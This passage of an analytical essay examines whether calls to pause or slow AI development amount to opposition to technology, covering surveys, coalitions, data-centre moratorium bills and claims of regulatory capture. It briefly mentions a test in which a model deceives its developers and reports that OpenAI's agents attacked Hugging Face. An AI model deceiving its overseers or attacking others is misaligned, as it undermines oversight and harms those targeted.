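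The historical record is strong evidence that new technology usually does more good than harm, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. However close humanity came to extinction in the past, anyone looking back will find that it survived, because otherwise nobody would be left to look. *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies* also points out that the most important risks from technology may not have appeared yet.

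Littlejohn, who works at the conservative think tank American Compass, worries in *Society Is Not Software* about irreversible damage that falls well short of extinction. AI companies release a model, see what goes wrong and correct it in the next one. He thinks this approach is fine for ordinary apps but arrogant for a technology that could transform schooling and self-government. Following Edmund Burke, he argues that things are easier to break than to restore, and that the innovator should therefore bear the burden of proof.

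Littlejohn's argument comes closer than Bostrom's to a general resistance to technological change. Television and the car also changed society irreversibly, and few people would now say their inventors should have had to prove the results would be good. But Burke's caution was about the pace of change, so someone who follows him can welcome a technology that arrives gradually.

### An exception for AI alone

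Many supporters of delay say they like technology and economic growth but make an exception for AI because it might kill everyone. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes both parts of this defence.

#### The electricity comparison

The post first argues that the exception will become too large to count as an exception. Simple growth models predict that AI capable of replacing human labour would make economies grow about ten times as fast. AI would then produce nearly all new technology, and stopping AI would be like stopping electricity in 1880. Electricity was only one technology, but most later ones depended on it.

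This argument makes a good case that a pause could sacrifice a lot of growth, but it understates how much progress would continue. Suppose the world economy would grow by 30% a year with more capable AI and by 3%, about its current rate, without it. A pause would then forgo nine-tenths of the possible growth, which is a large loss, but the world would keep getting richer about as fast as it does now, and people would keep inventing things.

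One commenter on the post expected even more to remain, predicting that growth would still rise comfortably above 5% a year if AI's basic intelligence stopped at 2027 levels, as companies adapted AI to robotics and other uses. At 5%, the economy doubles in about 14 years, compared with 23 at 3%. The commenter also expected robots to replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030 even with a pause, and added that no proposed pause would be completely effective.

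Another participant expected robots to miss the 10% mark with or without a pause, and pointed out that many pause proposals would limit the supply of AI chips, which companies also need to train robots. Robotics would suffer less than language models because its main shortage is data, but companies generate some of that data in simulations that use a lot of computing power. Neither side gave evidence for its forecast. The point about chips is sound, though, and it means that a pause might reduce growth from existing AI as well as from future systems.

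Even if the post is right that delay would sacrifice a lot of growth, supporting delay wouldn't make someone hostile to technology. If leading electrical engineers in 1880 had put the chance of generators killing everyone at 10%, people could have supported a pause and still admired the light bulb. The post does show that supporters of delay can't simply call AI an exception if delaying it means giving up most future progress, just as someone who rejects all wheeled transport rejects most transport.

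*AI as Normal Technology* also denies that AI is exceptional, but for nearly the opposite reason. If the large economic effects take decades, as it predicts, a short pause would do far less economic harm than stopping electricity, though there would also be less danger to justify it. A critic can't fully rely on both arguments, because the AI that could drive nearly all growth within a few years is also the AI most likely to advance faster than its safeguards.

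#### Whether extinction is a new kind of risk

The post's second argument is that technology has always threatened what people thought of as the world. Agriculture led to wars, slavery and population replacement that wiped out entire hunter-gatherer cultures. To those people it was the end of everything that mattered, yet humanity continued. The post argues that treating the human species as the whole world may seem just as narrow to future generations as treating one culture that way, because AI systems will be sapient beings whose lives matter too. It predicts that people and AIs will coexist peacefully, and says AIs turning violent would be a terrible tragedy.

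The comparison with agriculture gives hunter-gatherers a strong reason to oppose farming. If a tribe had known that farmers would kill or enslave its children, nobody would call its opposition a prejudice against farming itself. The people who took up farming also expected it to feed their own families and were not choosing to be replaced.

The argument also depends on AI systems having good experiences. If they feel nothing, nobody in a world of only AIs would enjoy anything. And even if the post is right about all this, a precedent doesn't make a risk any smaller. Supporters of an exception can accept that something similar has happened before, but they need to show that AI's risk is unusually large and irreversible.

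### Two accounts of progress

Elmore and De Simone, who lead the campaign group PauseAI US, argue in *Pausing AI is progress* that a pause could count as more progress than a series of rushed models, because it would be full of research and public debate. They begin with the Boeing 737 MAX that lost a door in mid-air. The aircraft was new and very complex, but passengers want aircraft to be safe before anything else.

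Elmore and De Simone accuse their opponents of putting all technology in the same category regardless of what it does, and of judging future technology by the successes of the past. They compare humanity to the Neanderthals, who lost their place in Europe to a more capable species. The hunter-gatherer comparison describes a similar event in terms of the success of the people who took over, while Elmore and De Simone put themselves in the position of the people who disappeared.

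A reader objected to the account of air travel, saying that they mainly wanted aircraft to be fast and would refuse a 20% gain in safety if flights took twice as long. The reader also pointed out that delaying the Covid vaccine by ten years for more tests would have done serious harm. This is a fair objection to putting safety above everything else. It is a weaker objection to putting the prevention of extinction above most other things, since a passenger who would accept a slightly riskier flight to save five hours might not accept a 10% chance of a crash.

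The two sides disagree partly about what "progress" means. If it means more powerful technology sooner, a pause is against progress by definition, but that doesn't show that a pause is unwise. If it means that people's lives get better, a pause counts as progress only if it leaves people better off, which is what the two sides dispute.

#### Protective technologies first

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is a more precise version of the idea that the order in which technologies arrive matters as well as the speed. As Thierer quotes it, the principle is that governments should slow dangerous technologies and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks. If a method of making dangerous viruses arrived in 2030 and a good defence against them in 2033, people would be unprotected for three years. Delaying the method by one year and speeding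 up the defence by two would remove the gap, and the world would still have both technologies.

Someone who wants to delay advanced AI but speed up protective work is hard to describe as disliking innovation, because they want more of it in some fields and less in others. In AI, the protective work might include tools for detecting a model's hidden aims, or fixes for software flaws made before models can exploit them.

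The principle is hard to apply, as Bostrom admits. A model that finds security flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Officials would also have to predict which technologies will be protective, and Thierer's strongest argument is that people are bad at such predictions. Bostrom thinks it is worth trying anyway, if only to gain some time.

### Whether the proposals say when to go ahead

After the 737 MAX lost its door, American regulators grounded similar aircraft for about three weeks, until airlines could inspect them. Everyone knew what had to happen before the planes could fly again. Proposals to delay AI vary a great deal in how closely they follow this example:

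| Proposal | Condition for going ahead | Who decides | Could developers or governments meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in the 2023 letter | At least six months pass, and new systems inspire enough confidence | Nobody named | The six months, yes; the confidence has no agreed measure |
| Pause in the Sanders bill | A new department has all its staff and has issued its rules | The department | Yes, if Congress pays for it |
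| Amodei's speed limit | 60 to 90 days pass | An agency, which could extend the wait | Yes |
| Treaty for a worldwide halt | Years of successful alignment research, expert agreement and strong controls on misuse | Governments | Perhaps, but it might take decades |
| Prohibition in the 2025 statement | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | Nobody named | Perhaps, but opponents could dispute it indefinitely |

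Pacing is the hardest of these to describe as opposition to innovation, because development resumes unless somebody intervenes. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a more ambitious plan from July, in which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence under a verified slowdown, taking perhaps a decade instead of a year. The plan sets a timetable for building the most powerful technology ever, which people who hated technology would be unlikely to propose.

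The condition in the Sanders bill is clear but has little to do with danger. The department could hire its staff and publish its rules without making any AI system safer. Congress could also prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department. Supporters who want the pause to depend on the risk would need to add a condition based on test results.

The treaty's conditions concern the danger, and other fields have satisfied similar ones. Engineers agree on how to build safe bridges and have long experience of bridges that stand. If alignment researchers never reach that point, the problem would have proved too hard, and the halt would continue, as its drafters intend. A critic can reasonably think the drafters overestimate the danger, but that is a disagreement about evidence.

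The 2025 statement is more vulnerable to this argument because it requires both scientific consensus and public support. Scientists and the public can disagree, as they have over genetically modified crops in Europe. Scientists could similarly agree that superintelligence is safe, yet it could remain illegal for decades because the public disliked it. Supporters would answer that the public is entitled to refuse something that could end its control over its own future. That is a respectable democratic argument, but it allows a ban to continue after the safety reasons for it no longer apply.

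Elmore and De Simone go further. They think solving alignment would be necessary but not sufficient, because people might come to rely on even a well-behaved superintelligence for every important decision. They suggest the world might also need institutions it has strong reason to trust, plans for mass unemployment, broad consent (for example, through a global referendum), and a cultural shift toward thinking more deeply about the future.

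No inspector could certify that such a shift had taken place. The printing press and electricity would have failed most of these tests. The charge of demanding impossible proof is therefore justified for this list, but the charge of disliking technology in general is not, because Elmore and De Simone apply the list only to superintelligence and say that earlier technology has done "incalculable good".

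## Whether calls for delay belong to a wider movement against technology

Some critics claim that people who want to delay AI are the newest branch of a movement that has fought technology for decades, or are at least allied with it. This could be true even if individual campaigners, such as Elmore and De Simone, admire earlier technology. Surveys, petitions and donations can partly test the claim.

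### Andreessen's enemies and Landau-Taylor's factions

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) makes the boldest version of the claim. It says a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life has lasted six decades under various names, including existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics, the precautionary principle and de-growth (the idea that rich economies should stop growing or shrink). Andreessen thinks many of these ideas come from communism and that people who believe them are full of resentment, though he says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people.

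The manifesto offers no evidence that these ideas belong to one campaign, such as a shared donor, organisation or leader. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle for holding back nuclear power, and some environmentalists did oppose reactors out of a general suspicion of industry. But a person can fear superintelligence and want many more reactors, and Andreessen doesn't try to find out how many people hold both views.

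Andreessen's manifesto also makes an argument that does not depend on technology having enemies. He believes that AI could prevent many common causes of death, so slowing it down would lead to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that his case would have been powerful if he had stopped at the danger of slowing innovation. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, complained that Andreessen cited 56 allies and nobody who disagreed with him.

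Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, gives a more careful account. His essay appeared in the magazine Palladium, and he describes several factions with different complaints about AI:

- People who fear that AI will cause human extinction, whom he calls "AI Doomers".
- People who worry about misinformation and biased algorithms.
- Unions, especially in Hollywood, that want to protect their members' jobs.
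- Moralists who dislike "AI slop", much as earlier moralists disliked comic books and novels.

According to Landau-Taylor, the people who fear extinction disagree about how to treat the other factions. Some denounce them as Luddites, some favour "alliances of convenience", and many are somewhere in between. Those who fear extinction first called their cause AI safety, then switched to AI alignment when people with smaller worries adopted the term. The same thing happened to the new name, and Eliezer Yudkowsky then proposed "AI Notkilleveryoneism", which never caught on. These repeated attempts to avoid being confused with their allies suggest that the factions are not a united movement.

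Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) also described battles among "deeply divided factions", some worried about the far future and others about chatbots and deepfakes. Bender was one of many critics of the 2023 letter. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that the open letters of 2023 outraged many AI ethics researchers, and that virtually all the critics thought the letters neglected problems AI was already causing.

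Journalists have sometimes grouped people who call for delay with other critics of technology. Lamont, in *Robot Wars*, placed Yudkowsky in a "growing band of neo-luddite experts" that also included workers worried about their jobs. Yet Landau-Taylor reports that Yudkowsky's plan is to wait for breakthroughs in enhancing human intelligence. A real opponent of technological change would find few technologies more alarming.

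### Whether distrust of technology predicts distrust of AI

A few leaders may hold different views from the public that supports them. The ideal way to check would be to ask the same people whether AI development should slow down and whether technology in general makes life better. Three large surveys come close, but each lacks part of this.

In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to a World Values Survey question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Among those who chose one or the other, 57% said good. The best predictor of their answer was whether they thought science and technology made the world better or worse. In the group of ten countries that includes the United States, Canada, Sweden and Japan, people who were one standard deviation more optimistic about science were about 14 percentage points more likely to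 view AI favourably.

This supports the critics, although a person's view of science leaves much of their opinion of AI unexplained. Flanders and Nungsari trained a model on several hundred survey answers and tested it on pairs of people, one who called AI good and one who called it bad. The model picked the more favourable person about 77% of the time. Without the question about science, it still did so about 75% of the time, partly because other answers carry some of the same information. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, people were on average less optimistic about science but more favourable to AI than people in the other groups of countries. The study has not yet passed peer review. It also measures opinions of AI, not support for delaying it, and someone could think AI will be good for humanity and still want it to arrive later.

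An American survey from May 2024 came closer to policy. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked 1,330 adults how strongly they supported further development of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The survey also asked whether science can overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. After allowing for other differences, each step towards faith in science went with 0.22 points more support for AI. Moving from one end of the scale to the other would therefore add

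6 × 0.22 ≈ 1.3 points

A similar move towards the precautionary principle would subtract only about 0.4 points. This is weak evidence about attitudes to technology in general, because the survey asked whether scientists should understand all possible problems before releasing more *AI* applications. Neither party nor religiosity predicted support for AI development, which would be surprising if one cultural camp were behind the opposition.

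#### What goes with support for slowing down

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, studied support for delay itself, using a survey of 1,099 American adults from summer 2023. Respondents rated statements such as "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" from 1 to 7. That statement averaged 4.9, and a ban on developing AI smarter than humans averaged 4.7, both somewhat above the neutral 4.

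The table shows how support for slowing AI relates to four other attitudes. Simple correlations range from −1 to 1. The last column shows how much support changes, in standard deviations, when one attitude rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

| Attitude | Simple correlation with support for slowing AI | Effect after allowing for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing AI as risky | 0.60 | 0.49 |
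| Trust in AI systems | −0.46 | −0.18 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.14 |
| Trust in governments to regulate AI | −0.05 | 0.16 |

People who want AI to slow down mostly think it is dangerous. This fits the campaigners' account of their motives better than the critics', but it doesn't settle the matter, because someone who distrusts all new technology would also call AI risky, and the survey had no questions about other technologies. On average, those who wanted a slowdown slightly disagreed that AI was likely to cause extinction, but agreed that it might harm future generations.

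Bullock and colleagues suggest that people who trust the government favour slowing AI because they expect regulators to do the job well. But the simple correlation between trust in government and support for slowing AI is close to zero, and people with less trust in governments specifically as a part of AI systems were somewhat keener on slowing down. Supporters therefore include many people who distrust powerful institutions, which is different from distrusting technology.

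#### People who like computers and worry about AI

Two YouGov polls show that Americans can be wary of AI while viewing other technologies favorably. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 72% said that computers had had a positive effect on their own lives, and the same share said so of the internet, compared with 66% for smartphones and only 30% for AI. In the other poll, 71% said that AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

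Different people answered the two polls, but if both represent the country, many Americans must hold both opinions. The smallest possible overlap is

72% + 71% − 100% = 43%

At least three-fifths of the people who think AI is moving too fast therefore also think computers have been good for them. This is weak evidence of enthusiasm for innovation, since computers are no longer new, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who are uneasy about AI mostly resent technology.

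Supporters' trust in science also suggests that calls for delay are not part of a wider movement against technology. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. Respondents most wanted scientific organisations and government regulators to decide how the technology should develop. The institute campaigns for a prohibition and chose the questions, so the figure for the pause may be too high. The pollster Public First found that more people considered a ban on new AI research a bad idea than a good one. Many of those who would support a pause for safety may therefore reject a wider ban.

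A fixed dislike of technology also doesn't explain changes in opinion well. According to Gallup (2026), Americans' views of AI improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, with the sharpest change among young adults. People who opposed technology as such would have had no reason to view AI more favorably during those two years.

### Who signs and who pays

Many people who build technology have signed the main safety appeals, including Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of AI companies.

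The funders' records also don't suggest opposition to technology, since most of the money comes from people who made their fortunes building it. Jaan Tallinn, an early engineer at Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The institute's largest gift, hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency, came from Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main funder of the grant-maker that has supported much of the research on AI risk.

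Labour and creative groups have other concerns, and often don't want AI development to stop. The contract that Hollywood writers won after their 2023 strike lets a writer use AI if the studio agrees, but prevents the studio from requiring it. The dispute over AI was about who controls its use at work and who profits from it. A union could win everything it wanted in such a dispute while AI companies continued to build more capable models.

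Religious concern is harder to classify. The 2025 statement against superintelligence attracted religious figures such as Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about AI that might have experiences of its own, found that members of the public who were more religious were keener on regulating and banning such AI, while AI researchers who were more religious were keener for governments to encourage it. Religion evidently doesn't push people towards the same side regardless of their other experience.

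The 2025 statement is the best evidence of a broad coalition, because AI scientists signed it alongside Steve Bannon. They agreed on one demand, and it would be hard to find another they all share. In a reply to Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* on the forum LessWrong, a reader made a similar point about people who fear AI. The reader argued that as more people notice what AI can do, they will naturally respond in different and partly incompatible ways, so nobody should expect a single safety plan.

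### The campaign against data centres

The critics' best evidence of an alliance is the proposal that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres that use more than 20 megawatts, according to Mother Jones' *Bernie Sanders and AOC are pushing a moratorium on data center construction* (2026). Sanders introduced his bill to ban superintelligence that September, which makes him the most prominent politician in both the safety campaign and the campaign against data centres.

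The second campaign began with different people and complaints. In December 2025 more than 230 organisations asked Congress for a moratorium, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill*. Food & Water Watch, one of the campaign's leading groups, works on food, water and the climate. MoveOn's *Fight back and ban construction of AI data centers*, a petition from Demand Progress, criticises billionaires' profits, environmental damage and high electricity bills.

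Some campaigners against data centres come closer to opposing a whole industry than the safety campaigners do. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch said it was still to be determined "if – not how" data centres could ever operate with enough protection for people. But these campaigners object to large buildings that use a lot of water and electricity, and others want only a temporary halt. Resistbot's *Support the AI Data Center Moratorium Act Now*, a petition with 1,410 signatures, says the bill is not about stopping innovation and asks that the public not have to pay for private companies' energy.

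Opposition to data centres also extends well beyond the organised left. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, complained that few people want higher energy bills for a chatbot that might corrupt a child. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a national survey of 1,330 adults early in 2026. Annenberg reported separately that 49% of them opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. This is partly the usual reluctance to live next to a large industrial building, but in YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026), 48% thought new data centres were bad for the country and 22% thought they were good for it.

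#### Whether safety groups joined in

Progressive Secretary's *Tell Congress to pass the "Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act"* names four supporters of the bill: Demand Progress, People Power United, National Campaign for Justice and the Democracy for America Advocacy Fund. All are progressive groups, and none is mainly concerned with AI safety. The bill therefore had organised support from outside the AI safety movement, though safety groups may be among the unnamed "other organizations" also listed as supporters.

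The sponsors of the data center moratorium bill sought support both from people worried about AI's social and economic effects and from people worried about extinction. Sanders warned of threats to jobs, democracy, privacy, emotional well-being and "our very survival as human beings", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). A critic could be right that he used the fear of extinction to gain support for an economic programme, but that would not mean that the scientists who fear extinction had the same programme.

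### What membership of a movement can show

A person's allies can provide evidence about whether an argument is true, but often provide none. Suppose that a voter thinks there is a 20% chance that frontier AI is extremely dangerous. She learns that a clean-water group supports a moratorium on data centres. The group worries about water, so it would be about 95% likely to support the moratorium whether AI was dangerous or not. Her estimate should remain

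(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 20%

The group's support doesn't affect how likely the danger is. Critics who mention such allies to discredit the safety argument wrongly treat that support as evidence against the danger.

Now suppose that an AI engineer asks for a slowdown. The voter thinks an engineer would be 30% likely to do this if AI was extremely dangerous and 10% likely if it wasn't. Her estimate should rise to

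(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 43%

The numbers are made up, but they show what a critic would have to prove. If engineers would ask for a slowdown just as often when AI was safe, perhaps to protect their companies from competition, their request should not change her estimate. A thousand more signatures would also provide much less than a thousand times the evidence, because engineers talk to one another and read the same reports.

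Whether people calling for delay belong to a wider movement against technology doesn't matter once others can examine their argument. If an engineer publishes a test in which a model deceives its developers, other researchers can repeat the test without knowing the engineer's politics.

#### Judging a coalition by what it would enact

A critic can make much better use of the evidence about allies by setting aside whether the coalition's claims are true and asking what law it would pass. Landau-Taylor thinks people who fear extinction will get a result they don't want, though he doesn't accuse them of hating technology. In his view, they inspired the founding of OpenAI by persuading software entrepreneurs that superintelligence was possible and immensely powerful. If they now persuade the US government too, he expects it to develop AI for military purposes, as it has done with other powerful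 technologies.

This is a serious warning, but the events of 2026 don't clearly confirm it. President Trump treated AI as a race with China but dismissed the danger, so campaigners can hardly have convinced him of their argument. Landau-Taylor's complaint that nobody can explain how going slower would lead to more care is weaker, because Gan models one way it could, by moving computing power to safety research during a pause.

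The data-centre bill is a more concrete example of what a broad coalition might produce. Its moratorium would last until Congress passed laws on many subjects. Mother Jones reports that these include electricity bills, climate change, privacy, civil rights, sharing AI wealth with the American people, and protecting the future of humanity. WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* adds job losses and union labour on construction sites.

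Someone who supports delay for safety has two reasons to dislike these conditions. The moratorium could continue because of a dispute over union labour even if researchers solved alignment next year. Congress would also judge whether its own laws were good enough, so it could lift the moratorium after dealing with electricity bills but doing almost nothing about alignment. The critics' rejoinder is right about this bill, regardless of what Hinton or Bengio may think of technology.

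Even so, the bill would ban the export of AI chips to countries without similar laws, a feature Leicht feared a hasty law would lack. A freeze on construction could also reduce the overhang, but it wouldn't stop anyone from training a more dangerous model in an existing data centre.

Sanders' September bill is aimed much more at frontier AI, and its pause doesn't depend on electricity bills or union labour. So campaigners can sometimes work with a politician who has many other complaints without diluting their demand. Neither bill has left committee, and nobody knows which would survive negotiations in Congress. Safety campaigners would be wise to say in advance which conditions they would refuse to support.

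### The same test for the critics

Opponents of delay have allies and interests too. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in companies including Facebook, Lyft and Twitter, according to The Conversation's *A new Silicon Valley manifesto reveals the bleak, dangerous philosophy*. He would probably oppose a slowdown whether or not AI was dangerous, so by the voter's reasoning his opposition should hardly change her estimate, though his argument that delay would cause deaths still deserves an answer.

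*Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*, a New York Times article by Huang and Isaac, described other critics with a direct interest in the outcome. At the time, Jensen Huang ran Nvidia, which sells the chips, Aidan Gomez ran Cohere, a smaller AI company that competes with the leaders, and Clément Delangue ran Hugging Face, which Nvidia had just agreed to buy for $12.9 billion. Delangue also had a reason to take the danger seriously, since OpenAI's agents had attacked his company. He said that a handful of leading companies would not solve AI safety behind closed doors, which challenges who controls the work without denying that it is necessary.

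The industry also spends money on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that started in August 2025, had more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who prefer light national rules for AI. The industry funds the other side too, as Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who want stricter rules. Donations are also a poor guide to what donors think about the danger. Brockman, for example, later helped write OpenAI's proposal to limit how capable superintelligence may become.

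The critics also have alliances of convenience. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng (2023) argued that fear of runaway AI "hampers innovation", then thanked Bender for showing how the pause letter added to the hype about AI. Ng thinks that AI is improving millions of lives, which is far from Bender's view. Their agreement about the letter is not evidence for or against either's views, and it does not make Ng an opponent of AI.

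Some critics draw much looser associations. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial against Amodei's September essay, praised Trump for rejecting moratoria on data centres, though none of Amodei's three steps was such a moratorium. A reader who knew only the editorial could easily think that Amodei and Sanders wanted the same law.

It is also fair to judge critics of a pause by what their side would enact. A person may oppose a pause and still want companies to test their models, report accidents and pay for the harm they cause. The Los Angeles Times reported that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered too burdensome. If Congress did this without passing strong national rules, opponents of a pause could help to remove protections that many of them support. Their position would be much like that of a scientist who wanted time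 for alignment research but ended up in a dispute about union labour.

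## Whether delay protects the leading companies

When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, rivals and investors accused the leading companies of trying to hold back everyone else's innovation. The accusation assumes that the companies support AI and want less competition in selling it.

Regulatory capture happens when a law or agency that should protect the public ends up serving the industry it regulates. A company can achieve this without bribery, because it knows its products better than officials do and can recommend rules that it already follows but its rivals would find expensive. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that in AI, capture would happen through concern about safety.

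In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described a related pattern that he called "Baptists and bootleggers", after laws in the American South that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the bans shut their legal competitors for the day. The two groups did not have to meet, and the Baptists could be sincere.

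### What rivals and investors said

The investor Michael Burry, who predicted the 2008 housing crash, called the proposals "self-serving" because competition was "coming up fast", Asianet Newsable reported. He added that warnings about dangerous AI were useful "hype & puffery" for companies preparing to sell shares. Hype could attract investors even if no government passed a rule, so attracting investors is a separate motive from holding back rivals.

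David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until March 2026, thought Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down if their unreleased models were really dangerous. "You guys are the frontier," he told them. He objected that they wanted their preferred regulations in return. In August he had argued that governments often regulate because rich industry groups persuade them to write the rules a certain way, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026).

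Smaller developers worried that a freeze would keep them behind the leading companies. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, backed by the United Arab Emirates, said that in a freeze "whoever has the strongest model today" would dominate the market. He estimated that his institute's own model was about six months behind the best. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, said "a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most computing power, money and access to customers.

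Bellamy and Frosst work for competitors of the leading companies. Alvaro Bedoya, a member of the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, has no such obvious stake but was just as worried. He told NPR that rivals that could no longer compete on quality would have to sell themselves to a leading company or close. But all three men were describing a freeze, and Amodei says he wants development to continue.

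### How a rule could hold rivals back

A freeze stops trailing companies from overtaking the leaders. Other safety rules can have a similar effect because they cost smaller companies a larger share of their revenue. If a compulsory test costs $20 million, a company with $40 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on the test, while one with $100 million spends 20%.

A company that runs its model on its own computers could also comply with a rule requiring it to monitor how people use the model or to withdraw it after release. The developer of an open model, which anyone can download and modify, could do neither. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Amodei wants compulsory testing for both kinds of model and says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open ones. Identical tests could still keep more open models than closed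 ones off the market. That would be unfair if the tests were arbitrary, but a dangerous model is a bigger problem if nobody can recall it.

The best evidence for the critics is Anthropic's policy towards Chinese competitors. In its position on open-weights models, Anthropic supports chip controls and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). It says distillation can bring Chinese companies within a few months of the American frontier. Stopping it would therefore slow some of the companies closest to catching up. Anthropic gives national security as its reason, but the policy would also protect its sales.

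The leading companies don't all agree, however. In July 2026 OpenAI joined Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies in urging Washington not to restrict open models, but Anthropic refused to sign their statement.

### A follower six months behind

Whether delay protects the leader depends mostly on which companies it applies to. Suppose two companies advance at the same speed, one six months behind the other, and AI becomes dangerous a year of progress beyond the leader's current model. The table compares four policies that each last 12 months, after which both companies return to full speed.

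| Policy | Gap after 12 months | When the follower matches today's best model | When somebody reaches the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6 months | Month 6 | Month 12 |
| Freeze on everyone | 6 months | Month 18 | Month 24 |
| Leader alone works at half speed | None | Month 6 | Month 18 |
| Nobody may exceed the leader's current level | None | Month 6 | Month 24 |

Bellamy is right that the freeze prolongs the time during which only the leader can sell a model as good as today's best. It triples that time, although it doesn't widen the gap between the leader and the follower. Slowing only the leader lets the follower catch up after a year, but it delays the danger by only six months because the follower never slows down.

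A cap at the leader's current level delays the danger for as long as the freeze does and still lets the follower catch up, so a government can get a delay without protecting the leader. The cap's safety drawback is that the two companies would be level when it ended, and neither would have a lead that gave it time for extra precautions. The follower might take longer than six months to catch up if it had been learning mainly by copying the leader.

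The 2023 letter proposed a cap of this kind, since it would have stopped only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk, its best-known business signatory, launched an AI company that year. A pause would have helped him catch up with OpenAI, so a self-interested person can want a limit whether they are behind or ahead.

### What the leaders would lose

Leading companies also lose revenue when they slow down. If customers spent $1 billion on AI in the first month of a year, and monthly spending then rose by $50 million each month as models improved, a leader with 70% of the market would take in $10.7 billion over the year. Under a freeze that kept monthly spending at $1 billion, it would take in $8.4 billion. Assuming the additional usage cost nothing to serve, the freeze would raise the leader's profit only if it saved more than $2.3 billion on developing new models.

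A freeze is more likely to profit the leader if the follower was about to catch up. If the leader's share would have fallen to 50% halfway through the year, it would have taken in only $9 billion without a freeze, and a freeze that saved it $600 million would be profitable. Burry's suspicion is therefore most reasonable when a leader asks for a freeze just as rivals are catching up.

Companies might be tempted by a pause simply because it would save money. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* argues that a pause would give overstretched companies time to recoup their spending and a public excuse if their models stopped improving. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, so Anthropic, at least, does not appear to need that excuse. Amodei's version of pacing would also save much less than a freeze, because companies would keep training new models.

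Some of the companies' delays applied only to themselves. OpenAI paused training on Astra for a little more than two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic's six-week postponement also applied only to Anthropic. A company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would have had no reason for either delay, although delays this short are an easy way to look responsible before a share sale.

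Amodei's main reply is that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors", as Fortune (2026) reported. In his post, archived by the newsletter The Code, he says that two California safety bills, SB 53 and SB 1047, exempted companies below a certain size. Anthropic supported SB 53 but was ambivalent about SB 1047. Such exemptions address the complaint about fixed costs, but they do not help a large company that is six months behind.

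He also concedes that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing. Developing AI at full speed could therefore be worse for smaller companies than slowing down. If each model helps to build the next one faster, a six-month lead could soon grow too large for anyone to close, and slowing that process would give companies that are behind a better chance of catching up.

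### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and the plaintiffs say Amodei's essay publicly proposed such an agreement (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. The plaintiffs also allege that company representatives had been meeting regularly since July.

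Critics quote Amodei, who wrote that a coordinated strategy would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". To them, this sounds like a promise that the leading companies will stay ahead, though any company would want that assurance before agreeing to slow down.

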